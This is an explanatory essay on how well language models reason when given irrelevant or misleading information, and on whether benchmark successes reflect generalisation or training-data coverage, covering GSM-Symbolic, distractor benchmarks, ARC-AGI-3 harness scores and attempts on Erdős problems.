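The paper's best-known experiment adds to each question a clause that doesn't affect the answer. These questions are called NoOp, for "no operation". In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two of the models, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

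The table gives average accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | New names and numbers, plus an idle clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Adding one irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, while adding two clauses that required calculation lowered it by only seven. The extra length and complexity therefore can't explain the larger drop.

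Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by changing the eight worked examples. One set had eight solutions to the test question, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. The other had solutions to different NoOp questions, each correctly ignoring the irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better with either set, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with the second, though some weaker models improved a lot with the first. The researchers concluded that the language models of the time could not reason formally and were imitating steps from their training data.

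### How many models do new numbers affect?

The paper makes two separate claims, one about changing the names and numbers in a problem and one about adding irrelevant clauses. Critics challenged the first on statistical grounds.

If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a gap of a few points between the original questions and the new versions could be due to chance. The original analysis treated the score on the original questions as exact. In an appendix to the published version, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

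They defend their assumptions by arguing that somebody who understands a problem should be able to solve it whatever the people in it are called, and that any variation between renamed versions is therefore a bad sign. They grant that people aren't perfectly consistent either, but expect the variation to be very small on sums this easy.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They used a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others:

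$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\alpha+u_i+\beta v$$

Here $u_i$ is the difficulty of template $i$, and $v$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version of it. A negative $\beta$ means the new versions are harder for that model. To see how uncertain $\beta$ was, they fitted the formula to each of 2,000 random samples of the templates.

The effect was significant in 8 of the 20 models. At the usual 5% threshold, about one model in 20 would show a significant effect by chance even if new names and numbers made no difference, so eight is more than chance would produce. But the decline was much less widespread than in the original paper. The other 12 models may still have a weakness too small to detect with 100 templates.

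Nearly all the models did worse on the new versions, but this could still be chance, because they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to show a drop.

There is some evidence that they were easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contain larger numbers, although the original paper says the range did not increase significantly. They measured the load of numbers in a question by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits:

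$$\gamma=\sum_{n}\log_{10} n$$

In the kiwi problem, 44 and 58 give a load of about 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4. If Oliver had picked 440 and 580, the load would be 5.4, because each of the two extra digits adds one. After allowing for $\gamma$, the effect of new names and numbers was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were unlikely to matter much. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B's answers were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But this small difference adds up over several equations. In a four-equation solution, the chance of getting every equation right would be about 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions, which would explain roughly two points of Gemma's eight-point drop.

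Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight affected models the same problems in four other formats. Two formats had the model write a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The results varied a lot by model:

- Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote code, which points to weak arithmetic.
- Gemma 2B stopped doing worse when its answer began with a list of the given quantities. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
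- Llama 3 8B often gave no answer at all in the new word formats.
- For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, the researchers found no better explanation than the original one, that the models were repeating learned patterns.

The paper acknowledges that these diagnoses are guesses from the models' behaviour. Still, the pattern-copying explanation was supposed to cover language models in general, and it now has clear support in only two small models out of 20. The re-analysis didn't include GPT-4o, any newer model or the NoOp questions.

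### Is the idle clause really irrelevant?

The drops on NoOp questions are far too large to dismiss with this kind of statistical objection. The objection to these results is that the added clauses may be relevant to the problems.

People usually mention things for a reason. If somebody says that five of the kiwis were small and then asks how many there are, a listener may wonder whether the small ones count. In another of the paper's examples, a customer buys ten loaves at \$9 and ten muffins at \$3. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the customer plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is \$60, which ignores the donation. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered \$39, a fairly natural reading given that the question introduces the donation with "if".

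Other examples are harder to excuse. In one problem, Liam buys stationery for \$291 in total, and the task is to find what he should pay now, with the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is \$291, but o1-preview answered \$261.90, which is last year's price.

An informal replication in March 2026 aimed to measure how much of the drop comes from ambiguous clauses. It covered GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the NoOp questions, so the replicators had Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 altered questions, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, they found almost exactly the same drop as the original paper.

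Next they had two language models, Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, sort the clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and actually relevant. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 as truly irrelevant. One of these offered a discount on orders of 50 or more, when the order was smaller than that. Another said that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. One rejected clause said that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later turned out to be worth two points, which could change the total. On the 117 accepted questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

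This is good evidence that the 32-point drop doesn't measure how badly GPT-4o reasons. A model that used every number in the problem would have made mistakes on the accepted clauses too. But the replication has several weaknesses, some more serious than others.

The sample is small, at 117 questions. With accuracy around 95%, the margin of error is about four points either way, and somewhat more because many questions come from the same templates. A sample of this size can rule out a loss of 30 points but not a loss of three or four.

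The two auditors also disagreed about what counts as irrelevant. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and the other auditor kept 36%. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.32. If that figure refers to the choice between keeping and dropping a clause, they agreed on about 73% of clauses, compared with about 61% expected by chance. The disagreement matters less than it might because the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection.

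A more serious problem is that the filter may have removed clauses that are clear but likely to mislead a model, as well as ambiguous ones. Nobody is likely to use the number of siblings in a calculation. But the rejected clauses include one about last month's sale price, which resembles the clause about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. Most people would say that the price for Liam is clear. If a strict auditor rejects every clause of this kind, models will find the remaining questions easy, even if they would have made real mistakes on the others. Language models both wrote and judged the clauses, so an auditor may call a clause ambiguous because it tends to mislead language models.

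Ambiguity doesn't explain one result of the original experiment well. If models use the irrelevant clause because its presence in the question suggests that it matters, eight worked examples that ignore such clauses should correct the mistake. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 did not improve with those examples. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures of small models from 2024, though it may explain most of those of GPT-4o and its successors.

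Giving people the same questions would be the obvious way to settle the matter. If most of them also subtract the small kiwis, the problem is with the question.

### Numbers with nothing to do

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated the effect of irrelevant information being tempting to use from the effect of it merely being present. They tested three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on 5,000 questions in each of several versions.

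For the NoOp version, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person picked one that left the answer unchanged but could plausibly distract. The researchers then wrote a neutral clause of matching length that used the same digits in a description implying no calculation. A third version replaced those digits with words such as "some".

The table gives the accuracy each model lost compared with the unpadded questions, in percentage points, when it reasoned step by step.

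| Model | Neutral clause, no digits | Neutral clause, same digits | NoOp clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |

Extra words alone had almost no effect on scores, but adding an irrelevant number lowered them by two to eight points. That drop is hard to attribute to a reasonable reading of the question, because the researchers wrote these clauses to suggest no calculation. The rest of the NoOp loss comes from what the clause appears to mean, and some of that loss may again be due to ambiguity.

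These results don't contradict the replication. A test with 117 questions could easily miss a loss of two to five points, and none of the three open models is as capable as Claude Opus 4.6.

### Where the wrong sum comes from

Qu and Gomes also looked inside the models to find where the error arises. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. In Llama, which has 80 layers, they found signs of four stages:

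1. By layer 22, the model has dropped the names and other details of the story.
2. By layer 36, it has settled which operations to perform.
3. At layer 40, the particular numbers enter.
4. In the remaining layers, it computes the result.

To find the stage at which NoOp clauses do their damage, they took questions that Llama solved with the neutral clause but got wrong with the NoOp clause. At one layer at a time, they overwrote the internal values for the NoOp question with those for the neutral one and let the model carry on. They scored the effect as

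$$\rho=\frac{\ell^{*}-\ell_{\text{NoOp}}}{\ell_{\text{neutral}}-\ell_{\text{NoOp}}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the log-probability of the final answer and $\ell^{*}$ is its value after the swap. A score of 1 means that the swap repaired the damage completely. The score was 1.00 up to layer 22 and had dropped to 0.10 by layer 36. After that, changing the question's representation came too late, because the model had already taken a plan from it. The same happened between the corresponding layers of the other two models.

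Attention heads are components that carry information from one word to another. The researchers picked out 134 heads in those layers that pushed against using the idle clause, and doubled their output. Llama then solved 51% of the NoOp questions it had got wrong. Doubling the output of a similar number of heads elsewhere in the network fixed 19%, so part of the gain came from disturbing the model, regardless of which heads were changed. When the researchers switched off all 297 planning heads that pushed for or against using the clause, accuracy on questions that Llama normally solved fell to 2%, compared with 98% when they switched off 297 other heads.

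This supports the view that the models work through these problems in an orderly way and go wrong at one step, choosing the operations. It doesn't show whether the choice was a mistake, because a model misled by the mention of small kiwis and a model that interprets the question as excluding them would both plan to subtract five.

### Distractors with a second check

Other tests try to make sure that the added material is irrelevant. GSM-DC (2025) builds each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which, then adds quantities that the answer doesn't depend on. Models still made more errors with these additions, both in choosing the steps and in the arithmetic.

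In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Dipta and Kar (2026) added distractors to word problems in Bangla. They had GPT-4.1 confirm that the answer stayed the same, and then a native speaker with mathematical training reviewed each problem. They kept 3,685 problems with three kinds of distractor: facts about a different person or place, other properties of the same objects, and events with no net effect, such as a cancelled purchase.

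All seven open models tested did worse, by varying amounts. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one of the two problem sets. On the other, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 88.0% to 70.5%, and its answers became almost twice as long. Quantities belonging to someone else caused the most trouble.

A human reviewed the problems, which makes it less likely that ambiguity explains these drops. But the review was mainly meant to confirm that the answer hadn't changed, and a problem could pass that check and still have more than one sensible reading. The models were also small (3 to 12 billion parameters) and working in a language with relatively little training data. The problems contained 2.7 distractors on average, compared with one in a NoOp question.

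The paper's remedy is to have the model write out a diagram of the calculation and mark each quantity as relevant or not. A program then computes the answer from the relevant quantities. On the problem set where Qwen 3 8B lost 17.5 points, Gemma 3 12B still lost 14.4 points after being trained to do this, compared with 22.5 when it reasoned in ordinary text. This training included no problems with added distractors. The trained model's overall accuracy was 69.4%, close to Qwen 3 8B's 71.4%, and its answers were about a ninth as long.

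CatAttack (2025) uses an automated search to find short, irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about cats, that make reasoning models more likely to get a mathematics problem wrong. Because the search looks specifically for sentences that cause errors, its results, like the opponents that beat KataGo, show that a weakness exists but not how often ordinary irrelevant text would trigger it.

### Long documents and old conversations

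A model that searches the web or handles customer requests may receive pages of material, much of it useless, which is far more distracting than a stray clause in a sum. To test the effect of such material, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built NoisyBench from 11 existing sets of tasks, ranging from competition mathematics and questions about documents to simulated customer service. Each task comes in four versions: one clean, one with a random document, one with a random old conversation, and one with a misleading text that a language model wrote to look relevant to that task.

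The table gives average scores for four of the seven models.

| Model | Clean | Random document | Random conversation | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The performance of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the comparison, fell in relative terms by 9.0% with a random document and 38.3% with a misleading text. The paper's abstract mentions drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, but that figure comes from the 8-billion-parameter model in the last row.

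The way Lee and colleagues average the scores makes the falls look larger. They use the harmonic mean, which for $n$ scores $x_i$ is

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/x_i}$$

A single very low score sharply lowers this kind of average. The small model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for much of its 81% overall drop. An ordinary average over the same 11 tasks still shows large drops, about 45% instead of 81% for the small model and about 29% instead of 38% for Gemini.

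The losses are also uneven. Misleading texts lowered Gemini's score on competition mathematics only from 87.7 to 83.2, but cut its score on one set of questions about documents from 87.3 to 37.4. The model can work out a mathematical answer for itself, but when the answer has to come from documents, it must tell the misleading text from the real source. An old conversation did little harm to Gemini's answers about documents, but it nearly halved the model's score on retail customer service, from 74.8 to 40.0, perhaps because a shop assistant has some reason to treat an earlier conversation as part of the current one.

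A similar question to the one about the kiwis applies here. The researchers filtered out distractors that would have helped with a task, which removed 2.7% of the data, but that doesn't establish that a sensible reader would have dismissed the rest. Trusting a misleading document is a serious fault in a system that searches the web, but it is different from being unable to ignore noise.

Adding a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 90.0 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 87.0. The paper wrongly cites much larger drops, to 60.5 and 33.7, as evidence that mere random distractors can make models misbehave. Its own table lists those scores under misleading texts.

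The models reasoned longer when a distractor resembled the question more closely, but they were right less often. Longer distractors didn't have the same effect, so the extra reasoning wasn't just a response to having more to read. Giving a model tools, such as a search function and a calculator, raised its scores on clean tasks and lowered them on noisy ones. Lee and colleagues think that models with tools rely too heavily on what they retrieve and then carry early mistakes into later steps.

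### Rewarding a model for finding the useful part

Telling the models to look for the relevant material rarely helped, and training them on worked examples mostly made them worse. Reinforcement learning worked better. Its simplest version rewards a correct final answer, but the reward is the same whether the model found the answer in the right document or already knew it. When the answer is wrong, the reward also doesn't show whether a distractor caused the error.

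Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward, called rationale-aware reward (RARE). While reasoning, the model puts the helpful information, copied or paraphrased, between a pair of markers. A second language model compares that passage with a reference passage, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. During training, the model's reasoning followed distractors less often, and its final answers were right more often.

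These are the average scores with misleading texts.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The second reward added about two points in each case. For the two smaller models, most of the gain came from the ordinary reward. The paper reports a much larger benefit for Qwen3-4B with random documents, where the average was 38.1 with the ordinary reward and 55.5 with the second. The 55.5 is probably a mistake, because the 11 scores it summarizes have a harmonic mean of about 44.7.

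RARE also depends on outside information about what matters, because a person or, in this case, another language model has to write the helpful passage before training starts. The passage serves much the same purpose as the group labels in Waterbirds.

### Which irrelevant text still matters?

Neutral text without numbers hardly affects models' accuracy on school arithmetic, even at 9 billion parameters. Irrelevant numbers cause a small but real loss of accuracy in open models up to at least 70 billion parameters. For models as strong as Claude Opus 4.6, the newest in any of these tests, the replication rules out the collapse that made the kiwi problem famous, but clearly irrelevant clauses could still lower accuracy by a few points.

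Irrelevant text that looks relevant is a bigger problem. Small open models use it even when a person has confirmed that it doesn't change the answer. Among stronger models, the best evidence of harm comes from tasks with documents, tools and earlier conversations, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance fell much more than it did in mathematics. It is unclear whether the successors to that 2025 model are as easy to mislead. The good results on arithmetic don't settle this, because a model can recalculate a sum but often can't check a document against another source.

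## Do large pretrained models succeed beyond their training data?

When a model fails an altered arithmetic problem, its skill is narrower than its score suggested. Success is harder to interpret, especially for a model trained on much of the internet, because the training data may have included similar problems. A person can look through a set of cow photographs and see that none of them show a beach, but trillions of words are too many to read, and many companies don't publish their training data.

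A high score on a new test therefore has two possible explanations. The model may have *generalised*, applying what it learned to a kind of problem absent from its training data. Or the training data may have *covered* the test, by including its questions or so many similar ones that the test was little different from an i.i.d. test.

If a model scores well because its training data covers similar material, its accuracy should depend on how common that material is, and should fall on forms of a task that few people write about. A model that generalises should also solve problems that don't closely resemble any in its data. There is no sharp line between the two, because any solution to a new problem uses some familiar parts, but we can still ask how different a problem can be from the training data before the model fails.

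### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures on the web by matching each one to its caption. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it needs no labelled examples for the task. This is called *zero-shot* classification. CLIP performed much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet when the test pictures came from a different source or had a different style.

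CLIP's robustness could have come from the amount of data, the captions, the training objective or the choice of pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests these explanations separately. The researchers collected the original captions of ImageNet photographs so that they could train a model with CLIP's method on the pictures that ordinary classifiers use. Switching from ImageNet to YFCC, a broad collection of photographs from a photo-sharing site, changed robustness substantially. The researchers concluded that the choice of training distribution matters most and that the size of the training set, the captions and the objective have little or no effect.

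This supports the view that CLIP succeeds because its training data covers the kinds of picture it is tested on. If a model has trained on sketches as well as photographs, a test on sketches isn't far outside its training data. But the study doesn't establish that CLIP needs to have seen every style it can handle. It also doesn't prove that variety is why one source of pictures works better than another, though that is the most natural explanation.

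*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) looks at individual concepts, such as a breed of dog or a type of aircraft. For CLIP-style models, the researchers counted how often each concept appeared in four training collections, the largest with about 400 million captioned pictures. They compared the counts with zero-shot accuracy on 17 classification datasets, and did similar comparisons for image search and image generation. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the count $n$:

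$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

If $b$ is five percentage points, ten times as many pictures of a concept raise accuracy on it by five points, and going from 50% to 70% takes 10,000 times as many. Such a model does poorly on rare concepts even if its average accuracy is high.

Common things might also be easier to recognise for reasons other than how often they appear. Dogs may be easier to tell from cats than one airliner is from another, whatever the number of photographs. The trend persisted when the researchers allowed for similarity between the training and test pictures, and when they used synthetic data, but neither check fully rules out this explanation. The result concerns how often a concept occurs, so a model could still perform well on unfamiliar pictures of a familiar concept.

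### Addition in base nine

Another way to look for coverage is to keep a task's method but change a rule that almost never changes. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) does this with arithmetic, among other tasks. Addition in base nine works like ordinary addition, except that you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. So 38 + 26 is 64 in base ten but 65 in base nine, because 8 + 6 makes one nine with five left over.

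Someone who understands carrying can add in both base ten and base nine, though perhaps more slowly in base nine. A model that has mostly memorized the answers to base-ten sums will do much worse in base nine, because people rarely write down base-nine sums.

The researchers tested GPT-4 and other language models of the time, and asked simpler questions to check that each model understood the changed rule. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the changed tasks than on the usual versions, whether or not the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

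In most cases, though, the models did better than chance under the changed rules, so some of their skill carried over, a possibility that the title's choice between reasoning and reciting leaves out. The results are from 2023 and may not hold for current models. Like the results on GSM-Symbolic's altered questions, they show that a score on the usual version of a task can overstate how general a skill is.

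### Reasoning with made-up letter puzzles

Researchers can know exactly what a model was trained on if they make all the training data themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses this approach to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

The puzzles use strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N. The other moves every letter one place along the string and wraps the letter at one end around to the other. A typical puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the string after each one.

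The researchers trained small models from scratch and then changed the task, the length or the format:

- On a pairing of operations that occurred in training, the model got every step and answer right. When the researchers left one pairing out, the share of fully correct solutions for it fell from 100% to about zero, although the other pairings used both operations.
- A model trained only on four-letter strings failed on slightly shorter and longer ones. It tended to add or drop letters to get back to the length it knew.
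- Changing the wording of the question also caused errors, and inserting extra symbols did more damage than deleting some.

Some answers were right even though the steps were wrong, because the two operations give the same result in either order. For example, ABCD can become NOPQ and then OPQN, or BCDA and then OPQN. A model that has learned only one order can write the steps for that order and still correctly answer a question about the other. Checking only the final answer would make it look as if the model had generalised.

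Further training on very few examples of the missing kind restored the model's accuracy. The researchers think this extended the training distribution slightly but did not improve the model's general reasoning. The result also suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed.

The most extreme test uses an operation that never occurred in training. Failure there was inevitable, because nobody could work out what an unexplained symbol means. The test with the missing pairing gives much better evidence, because the training data did show what each operation does.

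Small models may be a poor guide to large ones. The basic model in this study had four layers, while the Llama model that Qu and Gomes examined had 80. The difference in training data may matter even more. When a model has only a few pairings to learn, memorising each one works as well as learning the operations separately. A large language model trains on a great many procedures in different combinations, which would be much harder to memorise.

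The study therefore shows that a model can write out steps without having learned a general method, but it doesn't establish that large models lack one. Repeating the experiment exactly on a commercial model would require knowing what to leave out of its training data.

### Puzzles designed to be new

The researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a series of tests intended to solve this problem by making every task new. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the series. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the solution to one task doesn't solve the next.

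According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the best language model score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training tasks, which are meant for that purpose, but this meant the format wasn't new to the model.

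ARC-AGI-2 has harder tasks that combine several rules. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% under tight limits on computation (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026). The leading entries proposed a solution, checked it against the examples and revised it until it fitted. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The model had no comparable limit on computation.

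The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces it, explains that players get no instructions and aren't told the goal. They have to experiment to learn how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as a demonstration and scores models on others it keeps unpublished.

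The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline, $h$, scores 1% on a level, and one that fails the level scores zero. Later levels count for more. At launch, $h$ was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers \$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

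A model could therefore score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or by finishing some levels very efficiently and failing the rest, so the score isn't the share of games it finished. But ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human action count, and a model that barely finished every level within that limit would score 4%, so a score below 1% means that a model failed nearly everything.

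These are the highest official scores at several points in 2026, from tests that gave every company's model the same minimal interface.

| Date | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

The early failures looked like narrow competence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Pong, and played by the wrong rules. Within four months, a model could work out most of the games.

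### Why Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, also scored 99.9% on the same unpublished games. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and sends back its moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the problem in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out much of the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

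OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

ARC Prize largely accepted the argument, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects only to harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, not to general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports results from both its Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the model developer's own way of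 managing memory.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores and total costs at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
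| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference without the Provider Adapter but hardly any with it. A plausible explanation is that without the adapter, the model loses its earlier reasoning and has to redo it at every turn, which it does less well when it can think less. That doesn't explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

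Of the two scores, only the 62.7% is comparable with the other official scores in the earlier table. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises coverage, including TNW's own, that set the 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% is at least as relevant to whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, because the Provider Adapter doesn't contain the rules of any game. It preserves the model's own reasoning, much as a human player remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

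With a harness written for particular games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. The designers had done the generalising in advance, and their work didn't transfer to the second game.

Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format.

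### Practising for an unseen test

A company can't train directly on the unpublished games, but it can train on similar ones. The format has been public since at least March 2026, so a company could generate thousands of small games with unstated goals and reward its model for exploring them well. The unpublished games would then be new to the model in the same way that new CoinRun levels were new to an agent trained on thousands of other levels.

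The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump in the model's score, which ARC Prize attributes to better logical reasoning.

An independent test gives some reason for doubt. Guanghan Ning maintains a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as two other leading models, and improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

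Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, but he can't tell from his test what Anthropic trained on. A newer model doing worse on one puzzle is also weak evidence. Astra was released even later, so its developers had at least as much opportunity to train it on such puzzles, and we can't infer from its near-perfect score whether they did.

The result would still be meaningful after practice of this kind, because a model that can work out a new game after practising on many others has learned something more general than how to play any one of them. Whether that skill extends to problems that don't look like ARC-AGI games is an open question.

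### Open problems in mathematics

Another way to rule out copying is to set mathematical problems that nobody has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found solutions in published papers that Bloom's website had missed, which is useful work but a very clear case of coverage.

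*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) sets up a more careful test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. Mathematicians had studied most of them closely for decades, which makes a forgotten solution much less likely. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so people had to do that separately.

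Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of \$300, 72 hours of working time and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but this cost \$405, so it didn't count.

The third conjecture, Erdős's problem 1, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. One example is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of $2^n$.

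The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. The table includes the attempts from the original run.

| Problem | Result | Solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | \$47 to \$271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | \$154 to \$249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | \$363 |
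| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | \$617 |
| 56 others | – | 0 of 172 attempts | – |

Astra's two official solutions were not luck, since it solved those problems every time. The other models' zeros are weaker evidence that they can't solve them, because a model with a 50% chance on each problem would still fail both a quarter of the time.

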